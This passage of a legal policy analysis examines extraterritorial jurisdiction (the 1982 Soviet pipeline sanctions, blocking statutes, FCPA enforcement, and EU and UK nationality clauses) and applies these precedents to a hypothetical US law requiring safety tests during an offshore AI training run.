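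The extension applied to contracts that companies had already signed. *In the Wake of the Pipeline Embargo* (Cogswell, 1984) points out that these companies had to choose between breaking US rules and paying damages to the Soviet Union. Britain and France ordered their companies to ignore the US rules.

Dresser (France), a subsidiary of a Texas company, had agreed to supply 21 compressors. The French government requisitioned them, and on August 26 the company shipped three to the Soviet port of Riga. Two hours after the ship sailed, the US Commerce Department requested an order cutting Dresser (France) off from all American exports, and obtained it the same day, according to Appleton's *Dresser Industries* (1984). Twelve days later the department narrowed the order to oil and gas. It soon issued similar orders against companies in Italy, Scotland and West Germany.

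In its formal protest, the European Community (1982) argued that a company has the nationality of the country where it is incorporated and has its registered office, citing the International Court of Justice's 1970 decision in *Barcelona Traction*. It added that Congress had forbidden American companies to join other countries' boycotts, so the United States was imposing on Europe what it would not accept at home. The US Supreme Court had also applied the incorporation test earlier that year, when it held that a Japanese-owned company incorporated in New York was American and so had to obey US employment law.

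The US government replied that control of a company mattered more than where it was registered. Its lawyers pointed out that the American head of Dresser's compressor group had the authority to order the French subsidiary to obey or disobey the French requisition, and had chosen to disregard the American ban. That argument would be stronger for the example run, because managers in California approve each stage.

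A court in The Hague heard a similar dispute in *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV*. Sensor, a Dutch subsidiary of an American company, had agreed to sell a French buyer equipment for use in the Soviet Union, then refused to deliver because of the embargo. On September 17, 1982, the court ordered it to deliver. It found that the United States could not base jurisdiction on nationality, because Sensor was Dutch, and that sales to the Soviet Union had no direct effect on American territory. A state may also claim jurisdiction over threats to its security, but as Appleton recounts, the court limited this ground to dangers to national security or creditworthiness.

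American courts never settled whether the United States had jurisdiction over the French company. A federal court twice refused to suspend the penalties on Dresser, without ruling on that question. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on November 13, 1982, on Reagan's instructions. Appleton called the sanctions an "overwhelming failure", partly because American ownership of a foreign company had given Washington little power to stop its shipments.

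The penalties had some force because they cut the companies off from American goods, which the United States could do whatever the companies' nationality. A host-country subsidiary that depended on American chips would be vulnerable to the same threat, but only for future supplies, so it could finish a training run on chips it already had.

### The EU blocking statute

In 1996 the EU turned this resistance into a standing law, Regulation 2271/96, after Congress had just passed laws against foreign companies that did certain kinds of business in Cuba, Iran and Libya. The regulation's annex lists the foreign laws it opposes, and the European Commission can amend the list. In 2018, after the United States revived its sanctions on Iran, the Commission added more laws to the annex, including the Iran rules that bind subsidiaries.

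Article 5 forbids companies incorporated in the EU from complying with the listed laws, whether by acting or by deliberately failing to act. This includes, for example, a French subsidiary of an American company. At the time of the 2018 update, such a subsidiary could break US law by selling to an Iranian customer, and EU law by refusing the sale because of US sanctions.

Under the regulation, a company can ask the Commission for permission to comply with a listed foreign law if disobeying it would seriously damage the company's interests or the EU's. A company that suffers losses because of a listed law can also sue whoever caused them, and the court can seize that party's assets in the EU. Member states set the penalties for breaching the regulation, and their courts cannot enforce foreign judgments based on the listed laws.

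The EU's Court of Justice explained how the ban works in *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland*, decided in December 2021. Telekom Deutschland, whose parent company earned about half of its revenue in the United States, provided phone and internet services to the Hamburg branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank. In November 2018, shortly after US sanctions on the bank took effect, Telekom Deutschland ended the contracts without giving a reason, and the bank sued in Germany.

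The court held that Article 5 applies even if no American official has ordered the company to do anything. A company may end a contract without giving reasons, but if the evidence suggests that it was complying with a listed law, it has to prove that it had another reason. If it can't, a judge can cancel the termination, but must first consider whether keeping the contract would expose the company to disproportionate losses and whether the company asked the Commission for permission.

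The ruling leaves companies some room to obey foreign law quietly, since motives are hard to prove. It also protects a company with a genuine reason of its own. If the EU listed a US law on AI training, a developer could still pause a run in France to test the model under a safety policy it applied everywhere. The developer would be wise to adopt that policy before the US law passed, so that it could show that the pause did not depend on the law.

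### Similar laws in other countries

Canada's Foreign Extraterritorial Measures Act lets the government forbid Canadian companies to obey foreign measures that harm Canada's trade or sovereignty. An order under the act has long covered US restrictions on trade between Canada and Cuba. If an American parent tells its Canadian subsidiary to follow those restrictions, the subsidiary must refuse and report the instruction to the attorney general.

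Britain used its Protection of Trading Interests Act of 1980 in the pipeline dispute. The act lets ministers forbid businesses in Britain to comply with another country's trade measures if those measures apply outside that country and threaten British trading interests. It does not depend on a fixed list of such measures.

China adopted two such measures in 2021. Commerce Ministry rules let the ministry order companies not to comply with a foreign law that it considers unjustified, and let Chinese parties sue companies that comply. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law forbids organizations from carrying out or assisting other countries' discriminatory measures against Chinese citizens and companies, and the State Council issued detailed regulations for it in March 2025. Both give Chinese officials wide discretion, so an American developer with a subsidiary in Shanghai could not rely on a published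 list to predict what orders it might receive.

### A host country that wants the run to continue

Suppose the ban on untested training stages binds the subsidiary itself, and the tests in the example run would take six weeks. The host government, which has subsidized the data center and wants the finished model for its hospitals, orders the subsidiary to continue training without the tests.

The host country would not need a blocking statute to block a US order. France requisitioned the Dresser compressors, and the Fruehauf judges relied on ordinary company law. The EU's blocking statute, by contrast, would not apply until the Commission added the US law to its annex, which would give Washington some warning.

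A host country would also have less reason to resist a safety test than an embargo. European companies lost contracts because of the pipeline sanctions, which also interfered with their governments' energy policy. A test delays the work but lets it continue, and people in the host country might be among the first harmed if a dangerous model escaped control. The host would be more likely to resist if the tests took months, if US officials could use them to favor data centers in the United States, or if it suspected that the results would go to American intelligence agencies.

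### Companies caught between two commands

American law gives a company in this position some protection, but not a guaranteed defense. Under the doctrine of foreign sovereign compulsion, a company can argue that a US court should not punish it for something a foreign government forced it to do on that government's territory. Dresser made this argument, noting that its French employees faced penalties if they defied the requisition. The US government answered that Dresser (France) had not tried to get out of the order and had acted in bad faith by encouraging the French government to issue it.

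A training law would need to deal with the same maneuver. A developer that wanted to skip a test could ask a friendly minister to order the run to continue, then claim it had no choice. Congress could deny the defense to any developer that sought the order, did not contest it, or failed to warn the US government. It could also require the parent to stop sending money, code and staff, since a host's order to the subsidiary would not prevent the parent from doing so.

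Title VII, the workplace discrimination law, has a simpler exception. An American employer abroad may do what Title VII would otherwise forbid if obeying it would break the law of the country where the employee works. That exception suits a rule meant to protect individual workers, but in a law on AI training it would let any host government cancel the safety duty by passing a conflicting law.

Some American courts weigh the two countries' interests. The European Community's 1982 protest, which drew on a leading summary of US foreign relations law, listed factors that include each state's vital interests, the hardship to the company, the place where the conduct would happen, and the company's nationality. In the example run, the location of the computers and the subsidiary's incorporation favor the host country, while the developer's nationality and the approvals in California favor the United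 States. The outcome would be hard to predict, which is a problem for a developer that has days to decide whether to start the next stage. The Community argued that governments should weigh these interests when they write a rule, partly because courts might have no power to review it.

### Why friendly hosts might prefer an agreement

An agreement would give the host a say in the tests. Its own regulator could help carry them out, see the results and require the data center's local owner to cooperate. The United States would gain inspections and a duty on the 15 foreign engineers under the host's law, neither of which it can demand on its own. The developer would face one set of tests instead of two conflicting orders.

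Countries that compete to host data centers may still hesitate, because light regulation is part of what they can offer. The United States could use its chip exports as a bargaining tool, along with any exemption for countries with equivalent tests.

The terms of an agreement on AI training would have to be specific. In June 1982 the United States and its allies signed a joint declaration on trade with the Soviet bloc at their summit in Versailles. The United States presented it as a common policy, but President Mitterrand of France denied that it would change French lending to the Soviet Union. According to Cogswell, this disagreement was part of the reason Reagan soon extended the pipeline controls to subsidiaries. An AI agreement would have to settle who tests the model, at which stages, and which government can stop the run if the two disagree about the results.

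## The US foreign bribery law as a precedent

The United States led most of its major trading partners to adopt a rule it had first imposed on its own companies. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 (FCPA) forbids bribing foreign officials to win business. According to *Bribery Beyond Borders* (2025), it was the first attempt by any country to criminalize bribery outside its borders.

After the Watergate scandal, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, found that more than 400 American companies had paid hundreds of millions of dollars in bribes abroad. Many had hidden the payments by falsifying their accounts, according to the Justice Department and SEC's *A Resource Guide to the U.S. Foreign Corrupt Practices Act*. Congress responded by banning foreign bribery and passing separate accounting rules. The Justice Department prosecutes crimes under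 both, and the SEC brings civil cases against listed companies and their staff.

### Whom the bribery ban binds

The ban covers "issuers" and "domestic concerns". An issuer is a company that has shares on a US exchange or must file reports with the SEC, wherever it is incorporated. At the end of 2015, 923 foreign companies were registered with the SEC. A domestic concern is a US citizen, national or resident, or a business organized under US law or with its main place of business in the United States. The ban also covers the officers, directors, employees and agents of both groups, even if they are foreigners.

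At first, prosecutors had to show that the offender had used the US mail or another channel of American commerce, such as a phone call or a bank transfer through New York. In 1998 Congress removed that requirement for US citizens and companies organized under US law, so they can now break the law without doing anything in the United States. The change did not cover permanent residents living abroad, but an email to a head office in California would meet the original requirement. Other foreigners are liable only if they do something to further the bribe while in the United States.

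The offense does not depend on the bribe succeeding. A New York real estate broker gave a middleman $500,000 for a foreign official and was guilty even though the middleman kept the money. Congress could write a training law the same way, so that starting an untested stage would be an offense even if the model turned out to be harmless.

The FCPA can already apply to a bribe for an offshore data center's permit, because such a payment can count as a bribe to win business. In 2019 prosecutors charged two executives of the technology company Cognizant over a $2 million payment to speed up permits for a campus in India, according to Gibson Dunn's *2025 Year-End FCPA Update* (2026). An AI developer that paid an official for a faster building permit would also risk prosecution.

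### Answering for a subsidiary's books

The accounting rules require only issuers to keep accurate, reasonably detailed records and maintain adequate internal controls. An issuer's accounts include those of the subsidiaries it controls, so a false entry in a foreign office can make the parent liable even if nobody at headquarters knew. If the parent holds half or less of the votes, it only has to use its influence in good faith to get the other company to adopt proper controls. That weaker duty covers the equally owned joint ventures that the outbound investment rule misses.

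Prosecutors often use the accounting rules when they cannot prove bribery. Gibson Dunn explains that they do not have to connect a false record to an improper payment. The maximum prison sentence is also longer for a willful accounting violation than for bribery, at 20 years compared with five. Courts can fine a company up to twice what it gained from the offense, which is why the largest penalties are far above the fixed maximums.

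### Hoskins and the limit on reaching foreigners

The American subsidiary of Alstom, a French power and transportation company, hired two consultants to bribe Indonesian officials and secure a $118 million contract. Lawrence Hoskins, a British executive, worked in Paris for Alstom's UK subsidiary. Prosecutors alleged that he approved the consultants and authorized their payments, according to a summary of the Second Circuit's 2022 decision in *United States v. Hoskins*.

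Prosecutors first argued that Hoskins had conspired with people the FCPA covered. In *United States v. Hoskins* (2018), the Second Circuit held that Congress had defined precisely whom the government could charge, and that prosecutors could not use conspiracy law to add others. Outside the United States, the court said, foreigners can violate the act only as "agents, employees, officers, directors, or shareholders of an American issuer or domestic concern", a passage quoted in Reed Smith's *Second Circuit Cuts Back on the Extraterritorial Reach of the FCPA*.

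The government then argued that Hoskins had been an agent of the American subsidiary. A jury convicted him, but the trial judge found too little evidence of agency and acquitted him of the FCPA charges in February 2020. The appeals court upheld the acquittal by two votes to one in August 2022, according to Mondaq's *Hoskins I, II, III*, but his money laundering convictions stood.

The 15 foreign engineers in the example run are in a similar position, because they work for a subsidiary that is not a domestic concern. Prosecutors would have to prove that they were agents of the Delaware developer. The evidence might be stronger than it was against Hoskins, because managers in California approve the foreign team's work, whereas Hoskins was accused of approving the American company's plans from Paris. A training law could avoid the need to prove agency by expressly covering employees of controlled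 foreign subsidiaries, though the host country would probably object.

### How investigators get evidence from abroad

Companies supply much of the evidence themselves. Under a Justice Department policy of March 2026, a company can avoid prosecution if it reports its own violation, cooperates fully, fixes the problem and gives up the profits from it, provided there are no aggravating circumstances. The French medical device maker Balt gave up $1.2 million on these terms after bribing a doctor at a public hospital, according to Arnold & Porter's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026). Prosecutors still charged a former executive and a former consultant.

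A parent company may be unable to obtain evidence from a foreign company it doesn't control, even if it owns a majority. Millicom told the Justice Department in 2015 about bribery at TIGO Guatemala, a phone company in which it owned 55 percent. Millicom lacked the operational control to obtain key information, and the department closed the case in 2018. Investigators independently found new evidence in 2020, and TIGO Guatemala agreed to pay $118.2 million in November 2025. A developer with a majority stake in an AI joint venture might also be unable to produce the training logs, so its contract with the other owners should guarantee access to them.

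Whistleblowers can provide evidence that a company conceals. Under a Justice Department program begun in August 2024, people whose information leads to a forfeiture of more than $1 million can receive up to 30 percent of the first $100 million forfeited. They do not have to report to their employer first, according to the *2024 FCPA Year in Review* (2025) from the FCPA Clearinghouse, a Stanford project that tracks these cases. Anyone who took a meaningful part in the crime is ineligible. The same exclusion in an AI training law could disqualify the engineers who knew most about a skipped test.

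Most companies settle FCPA cases. The Justice Department often agrees to drop a case after two or three years if the company pays, cooperates and improves its compliance. It may also require the company to pay an independent monitor to check its operations, including its foreign offices. Because the company consents, the monitor can give the US government information from places it has no right to inspect itself. These monitors are appointed after a violation, but a training law would need them in place before a run began.

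Foreign police and prosecutors also help enforce the law. Interpol and Panama's border service arrested Jald Jensen, a former sales manager at the aircraft maintenance company BizJet, in May 2026, 13 years after the United States announced charges against him. He pleaded guilty that October, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026). Britain extradited the banker Asante Berko, an American and Ghanaian citizen, in 2024, and a US jury convicted him in August 2026. The evidence included emails, bank records and recordings of his statements.

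Evidence from abroad can still fail in court. In April 2026 a Texas judge threw out the conviction of Ramón Rovirosa, whom prosecutors had accused of bribing officials at Mexico's state oil company. The government had shown the jury translated WhatsApp messages without calling the translators as witnesses. It has appealed. Training logs would need less translation, but prosecutors would need engineers to explain them and prove they were genuine.

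### The enforcement record

The FCPA Clearinghouse counted 364 enforcement actions in the ten years to 2024. The sanctions in the table include money that companies ultimately owed to foreign governments.

| Year | Justice Department actions | SEC actions | Sanctions on companies ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 14 | 11 | 139 |
| 2016 | 30 | 29 | 6,173 |
| 2017 | 32 | 8 | 1,997 |
| 2018 | 29 | 18 | 2,960 |
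| 2019 | 37 | 17 | 3,114 |
| 2020 | 34 | 9 | 5,813 |
| 2021 | 16 | 4 | 360 |
| 2022 | 21 | 7 | 1,536 |
| 2023 | 13 | 9 | 698 |
| 2024 | 17 | 9 | 1,558 |

The 26 actions in 2024 came from only ten bribery schemes, since one scheme can lead to several actions. The commodity trader Gunvor ($662 million), the defense company RTX ($361 million) and the software company SAP ($235 million) together paid 81 percent of the 2024 total.

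The largest settlements involved several governments. The Brazilian construction company Odebrecht and its affiliate Braskem agreed in 2016 to pay at least $3.5 billion to Brazil, Switzerland and the United States. In 2020 Goldman Sachs agreed to pay more than $2.9 billion over bribes connected to a Malaysian state fund, and Airbus agreed to pay about $3.9 billion, most of it to France and Britain.

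These figures show that the United States can impose very large penalties for conduct abroad, including on foreign companies. But they do not measure how much bribery the law prevented, because nobody knows how many bribes went undetected.

### Whether the law cost American companies business

American companies complained that the FCPA gave an advantage to foreign competitors who could still pay bribes. Hines (1995), in *Forbidden Payment*, tested this by comparing American business in bribe-prone countries before and after 1977. That business fell sharply by four measures, including investment and aircraft exports. Hines concluded that the law had weakened American companies' competitive position without making bribery much less important.

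The timing is disputed. Brewster (2020), in *Enforcing the FCPA*, found that the government enforced the law weakly for its first two decades, so any early losses would have come more from companies' caution than from prosecutions. There is also evidence that American investors withdrew from corrupt countries only after other governments agreed to ban foreign bribery too.

Later research looks at the law's enforcement instead of its passage. Christensen, Maffett and Rauter, in *Policeman for the World*, studied the period after the mid-2000s, when US authorities began pursuing many more cases, including against foreign companies. Investment in countries with a high risk of corruption fell at least as much among non-US companies as among American ones. Companies making new investments there spent longer examining potential acquisitions, and companies already operating there reported fewer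 weaknesses in their internal controls. *Kicking Back against Kickbacks* found that the first FCPA case in a country slowed the later growth of American investment there, especially where the rule of law was weak.

Anti-bribery laws can also help companies. Crippa, who studied laws that many countries adopted together, found no effect on investment in countries with little corruption and an increase where corruption was moderate, because the laws gave companies a legal reason to refuse demands for bribes.

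Together, the studies suggest that American companies lost some business because of the FCPA, but lost less to competitors once the United States also pursued foreign companies. A US training law would have a similar problem if it slowed American developers but not their foreign rivals.

### Twenty years to a treaty

In 1988 Congress asked the president to negotiate a treaty with the other members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. They signed the Anti-Bribery Convention, which requires its members to make bribing foreign officials a crime, in December 1997, 20 years after the FCPA became law. According to *The FCPA's Expansive Jurisdiction*, the US Senate ratified the convention on July 31, 1998, and President Clinton signed amendments that November to bring the FCPA into line with it. Those amendments included the clause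 covering Americans who act entirely abroad. The convention took effect on February 15, 1999, and had 44 members by mid-2020.

Brewster argues that US officials deliberately held back on enforcement while they sought the treaty, because punishing American companies for what their competitors could do freely was unpopular. They increased enforcement only after the treaty was in place.

Members of the convention review one another's laws and enforcement, but many have brought few cases. *The Rise of Global FCPA Settlements* argues that foreign governments have cooperated with American prosecutors but have generally not become strong enforcers themselves. The United States instead created something close to a global regime by prosecuting foreign companies. It has pursued only a fraction of the companies it could, and Crippa (2023) argues that it is more likely to choose those with American investors,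 who make them more vulnerable to reputational damage.

### The 2025 pause

On February 10, 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to pause FCPA enforcement while it reviewed its policy, arguing that excessive enforcement put American companies at a disadvantage. On June 9 the department issued guidelines telling prosecutors to consider whether a bribe involved cartels, harmed identifiable American competitors, threatened national security, or showed strong signs of corrupt intent by particular people.

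Enforcement fell quickly even though Congress had not changed the statute. Gibson Dunn counted eight FCPA and related actions by the Justice Department in 2025. Jaeger reported that the SEC brought none, for the first time since 1999. The Justice Department's FCPA unit shrank to roughly a dozen prosecutors, less than half its earlier size. Prosecutors dropped the Cognizant case six years after the indictment, shortly before trial.

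According to the Global Anticorruption Blog's *FCPA Enforcement Data 2025* (2026), most of the cases in the 2025 total began under previous administrations, so even that total reflects earlier commitment to enforcement. The pause and the staff cuts may take years to show their full effect on new investigations, but Nephew (2026), in *A Year Later*, argues that they have already weakened enforcement.

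Prosecutions have partly resumed. In July 2026 an agricultural company agreed to pay $10 million and overhaul its compliance (Appel, *Ag company pays $10M and overhauls compliance under DOJ agreement*, 2026). The SEC had still brought no new FCPA case by mid-July. In November the Justice Department announced the first case under a 2023 law against foreign officials who take bribes (WilmerHale, *DOJ Announces First Enforcement of the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act*, 2026). The official, a Honduran consul, allegedly took the bribes in Atlanta, so the case does not test the law's reach abroad.

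In May 2026 the Justice Department asked a court to dismiss charges against businessmen linked to India's Adani Group over an alleged $250 million in bribes. It cited the difficulty of prosecuting foreigners for foreign conduct and said the scheme had no effect on American companies. The department had indicted the men on the same facts under an earlier policy.

Trump called the FCPA a "horrible law" in 2012, yet the two agencies brought 164 actions during his first term, more than in the term before or after it. A president's opinion of the law therefore doesn't determine enforcement by itself, but a direct order can stop it. The treaty partly offsets that risk because its other members can keep enforcing their own bribery laws. British, French and Swiss prosecutors formed a joint task force in March 2025, and Britain reached a settlement of about £15 million with the defense company Ultra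 Electronics in May 2026.

### What carries over to AI training

A records rule modeled on the FCPA would make a testing duty easier to enforce. Congress could require developers to keep accurate records of every large training run, including runs by their subsidiaries, and to document each test and approval. A developer would then be liable for falsifying a test report, even if prosecutors could not prove the model was unsafe.

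Tying the rule to stock listings would also cover foreign developers that raise money on US exchanges, which a rule based only on nationality would miss. A listed developer could not escape the rule by moving its engineers abroad, and giving up access to American investors could be very expensive. But a rule that covered only issuers would miss private developers, so the law would have to bind domestic concerns too.

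Foreign cooperation would be much harder to copy. Bribing officials was already illegal in the countries where American companies paid the bribes, and 187 countries had joined the United Nations treaty against corruption by mid-2020. A host government that helps American prosecutors is therefore often helping to enforce a principle of its own law. Training a model without safety tests is generally legal, so the host might refuse to seize records. It would probably also refuse to extradite an engineer, because extradition usually requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries.

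One FCPA defense could create a much larger loophole in a training law. Since 1988, defendants have been able to argue that the written law of the foreign official's country allowed the payment. Few can use this defense, because hardly any country has a written law that permits bribery. But if a training law excused whatever the host country's written rules allowed, a developer could avoid the law's tests by choosing a country whose rules expressly permitted untested training.

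An enforcement pause like the one in 2025 would also matter more for AI training. That pause lasted 119 days, slightly longer than the example run. A later administration can still prosecute a bribe paid during a pause if the time limit has not expired, but it cannot require tests between training stages once a model is finished.

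## Nationality clauses in EU and UK law

The EU and the United Kingdom also regulate what their people do abroad, but neither has a standard category as broad as "US person". EU sanctions apply to EU citizens wherever they live, while EU controls on technical help with weapons apply to residents. British laws on conduct abroad mostly apply to nationals, though the bribery law also covers residents. None of these rules requires anyone to test an AI model. A French or British developer could also move a training run abroad, and legislators who wanted a law to cover it there would have to choose among these definitions.

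### Whom EU sanctions bind

EU sanctions regulations share a standard jurisdiction clause. It is Article 13 of the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) No 833/2014* (2014), which restricts trade with Russia, and Article 17 of its sister law on asset freezes, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) No 269/2014* (2014). Under this clause, the sanctions apply:

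- on EU territory;
- on aircraft and ships under a member state's jurisdiction;
- to any citizen of a member state, inside or outside the Union;
- to any company organized under a member state's law, inside or outside the Union;
- to any other company, for business it does at least partly in the Union.

A French engineer who lives in Dubai and works for an Emirati company therefore may not service a restricted machine for a Russian customer, but her Moroccan colleague may if he does the work outside the EU, even if he has a French residence permit. The EU aviation safety agency's guidance, *Who must comply with the provisions of Regulation (EU) No 833/2014* (EASA, 2025), confirms that dual nationality does not release anyone from the sanctions.

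A French company's foreign branch is legally part of the company, so the sanctions bind it. They do not bind a subsidiary organized under foreign law unless it does business in the Union. If managers in Paris approved each stage of such a subsidiary's offshore training run, a regulator might argue that the subsidiary was doing part of its business in France and was therefore bound.

### Best efforts to control subsidiaries

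In June 2024 the Council of the European Union added Article 8a to its Russia sanctions regulation. The article requires EU citizens and companies to use "best efforts" to ensure that foreign companies they own or control do not take part in activities that undermine the sanctions. According to Baker McKenzie's *EU Commission Issues New Guidance on Best Efforts Obligations* (2025), the duty also applies to the sanctions on Belarus.

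The duty falls on the EU owner, not its foreign subsidiary. Binding foreign subsidiaries directly would have been hard to reconcile with the EU's own blocking statute, which forbids European subsidiaries of American companies to obey similar US laws.

Squire Patton Boggs' *Key Updates on the Best Efforts Obligation Under Article 8a* explains that an owner must take reasonable and proportionate steps suited to its size, such as internal controls and risk management. How much it must do depends largely on how much control it actually has. Mondaq's *Extraterritorial Application of EU Sanctions Targeting Russia* gives two examples from the European Commission's guidance. If a subsidiary sells restricted goods in Russia, that may indicate that the owner did not do enough. An owner may also breach the duty by letting a subsidiary use the owner's intellectual property to supply goods that EU companies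 may not export. Applied to a training law, the second example would suggest that a developer had to withdraw its code from a subsidiary that skipped a test.

Oppenhoff's *New EU Commission FAQs on the "Best Efforts" Obligation* reports that companies were unsure what to do when another country's law limited their control. Under the preamble to the 2024 amendment, foreign legislation can excuse an owner's loss of control if the owner did not cause the situation itself. This would excuse a developer if a host government seized its subsidiary, unless the developer had asked for the seizure.

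Article 8a is therefore closer to the American outbound investment rule than to the automatic liability in the US rules on Iran.

### Uneven enforcement by member states

The Council adopts EU sanctions, but national authorities investigate violations and national courts punish them. When the Commission proposed common criminal rules in December 2022, violations were always crimes in 12 member states, could be either crimes or administrative offenses in 13, and were only administrative offenses in the other two. Maximum prison terms ranged from two to 12 years.

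A directive adopted in April 2024 set minimum standards. For the most serious violations, member states must allow fines on companies of at least 5 percent of worldwide turnover or €40 million. They must also give their courts jurisdiction over crimes their citizens commit abroad. Many member states missed the May 2025 deadline for putting the directive into national law.

Fines based on turnover would also suit AI training, where there may be no sale on which to base the maximum.

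Even with common penalties, some member states may put less effort into enforcement than others. A French developer planning an offshore run would deal mainly with French investigators, while an Irish or Estonian competitor would deal with its own country's investigators, who might have less money or interest in the subject. An EU training duty would need a central enforcer to avoid this problem.

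### Technical help with weapons

*Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2021) controls exports of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. It also controls technical assistance, which includes any technical service, such as repairs, advice or training, even when provided by telephone.

According to Hughes Hubbard's *The New EU Dual-Use Regulation Enters Into Force*, a provider is anyone who gives help from the EU to another country. The term also covers people and companies "resident or established in a Member State" who give help in another country, or who help a foreign resident visiting the EU.

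The test is therefore residence, unlike in the sanctions clause. An Indian engineer who lives in Lyon is a provider when she works in Pakistan for a month. A French engineer who has settled in Pakistan is a provider only if he gives the help from EU territory.

Article 8 applies only to technical assistance with items on the EU's dual-use list, and only if the items may be intended for one of three uses. According to Steptoe's *Revised EU Dual-Use Regulation to Enter Into Force*, these are weapons of mass destruction, certain military uses in countries under an arms embargo, and parts for illegally exported military items. The provider needs authorization if the national authority has informed it of such a use. If the provider already knows of the use, it must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require authorization.

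This makes Article 8 much narrower than section 744.6 of the US export rules. An American bookkeeper at a foreign missile factory would probably need a license under section 744.6, but a resident of France doing the same job would probably not need one under Article 8, because bookkeeping is not technical help with a listed item. The regulation also exempts public information, basic scientific research, and help to a few close partners, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan.

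Member states can go further, as Germany does. Its Foreign Trade and Payments Ordinance covers German citizens as well as residents. A German who has lived in Pakistan for 20 years therefore still needs approval to give technical help there if the German export office has told him that the work is meant for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, even if the work involves no item on the EU's list. Germany also makes it a crime for its citizens to help develop chemical or biological weapons anywhere, even where local law allows it.

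EU institutions have criticized these differences. In its June 2026 resolution *Role of trade in strengthening the EU's economic security*, the European Parliament called the export control system "a patchwork of different national policies and measures" and asked for uniform controls and a Commission unit with power to enforce them.

The European Commission's *Report highlights EU's continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026) said member states authorized €77.6 billion of dual-use exports in 2024 and denied 487 transactions. These figures do not show how often people applied for permission to provide technical help. The Commission is now evaluating the whole regulation. Its public consultation was due to close on October 15, according to MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026).

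### Monitoring investment abroad

The EU has no equivalent of the American outbound investment rule, but *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2025/63* (2025) asked member states to review their investors' projects abroad in semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. The AI category covers generative systems that are trained with more than 10^25 operations, trained largely on biological data, or designed for biotechnology, space or defense.

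The recommendation differs from the US rule in ways that matter for offshore training. It covers projects in every country outside the EU, not just China. It includes new foreign subsidiaries and branches, joint ventures and transfers of know-how, and asks governments to record the movement of key staff. If the Delaware developer in the example run were French, the review would cover its new subsidiary even in a friendly host country, because the planned model is 100 times larger than the threshold. The review would also cover money the developer sent through an existing subsidiary.

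But the recommendation is not binding, and it only asks governments to gather information. Each member state could choose whether reporting was voluntary or mandatory. The Commission wanted the data because member states were not systematically tracking such deals, so nobody knew how much sensitive technology was leaving through them. *Economic security tools*, a paper from the Brussels think tank European Policy Centre, supports collecting this data because investors can share skills and techniques without exporting anything. It adds that the monitoring might reveal no real problem.

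Member states sent interim reports in July 2025. Full reports were due by June 30, 2026, after which the Commission was to decide what to do next. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) notes that progress is gradual because investment policy is still mainly a national power. Two weeks before the deadline, the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a screening system as soon as possible, limited to clearly identified risks.

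### UK sanctions and trade controls

Section 21 of the UK Parliament's *Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018* (2018) sets the limits of British sanctions. Ministers may regulate anyone's conduct in the United Kingdom, but elsewhere only that of UK nationals and bodies organized under UK law. They can extend the rules for such bodies to companies from places such as the Isle of Man or Bermuda. Foreign subsidiaries are not covered, and the act has no general duty like Article 8a.

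The act also does not cover what permanent residents do abroad. But its definition of a national includes several kinds of British status besides citizenship. One is British National (Overseas), which many people in Hong Kong acquired before Britain returned the territory to China in 1997. An engineer with that status is bound even if she has never lived in Britain. She generally cannot vote in British elections from Hong Kong, so Criddle's defense of laws that a state applies to its own citizens abroad would not easily cover her.

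Section 21 defines conduct to include omissions. A law on AI training would need to do the same, because the violation would often be a failure to run a test.

The United Kingdom also controls the arms trade between foreign countries. For the most sensitive goods, such as cluster munitions and torture equipment, a British citizen abroad needs a license to arrange a sale or to provide services such as finance or advertising. For small arms, she needs a license to arrange a sale but not to provide some ordinary services. For most other military goods, the controls apply only to work done at least partly in the United Kingdom, unless the destination is under an embargo. UK rules on technical help with weapons of mass destruction also apply to nationals abroad. A law on AI training could use the same approach, with wider duties for the most dangerous models.

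### Weapons crimes and bribery

Some British statutes criminalize help with weapons instead of requiring a license for it. Under the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, a UK national who helps develop or produce a chemical weapon anywhere can receive a life sentence. The Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 does the same for nuclear weapons. It defines participation as any act that helps someone else develop the capability to make or use a nuclear weapon, if the person knows or has reason to believe it will have that effect.

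The 2001 act also makes it a crime for a UK national to assist or encourage a foreigner to do weapons work abroad that would be illegal for the national. Like the American facilitation bans, this would stop a British manager from handing the work to foreign staff. Neither statute covers permanent residents acting abroad.

Under the Bribery Act 2010, a person who pays a bribe entirely outside the United Kingdom commits an offense if they have a "close connection" with the country. This test covers the same nationals and companies as the weapons statutes, plus anyone ordinarily resident in the United Kingdom. A Brazilian engineer living in London would be covered during a business trip, but probably not after moving away for good.

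Section 7 of the act goes further for companies. A business commits an offense if someone who performs services for it pays a bribe to win it business anywhere in the world, whatever that person's nationality. It has a defense if it can prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. The section covers companies organized in the United Kingdom and foreign companies that do part of their business there. In 2020 British prosecutors used it against Airbus, which is registered in the Netherlands, and the company agreed to pay them €991 million over bribes in five countries, including Malaysia and Ghana.

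### If the developer were French or British

Suppose the developer in the example run is French or British, and its 22 engineers are citizens of its home country instead of Americans. The three permanent residents are foreigners who live in that country, and the six managers work in Paris or London. No existing sanction or weapons law would restrict the run. The table shows whom a new training duty would bind abroad if it copied each law's definitions. Every law's definitions would cover the developer itself and managers who stayed in the home country.

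| Law copied | 22 citizens | 3 foreign residents | Foreign subsidiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export rule, section 744.6 | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU sanctions | Yes | No | Only for business partly in the EU, but its owner must use best efforts |
| EU technical assistance rules | While resident in the EU | While resident in the EU | No |
| UK sanctions | Yes | No | No |
| UK Bribery Act | Yes | While ordinarily resident in the UK | Only if it does business in the UK, but its parent may be liable |

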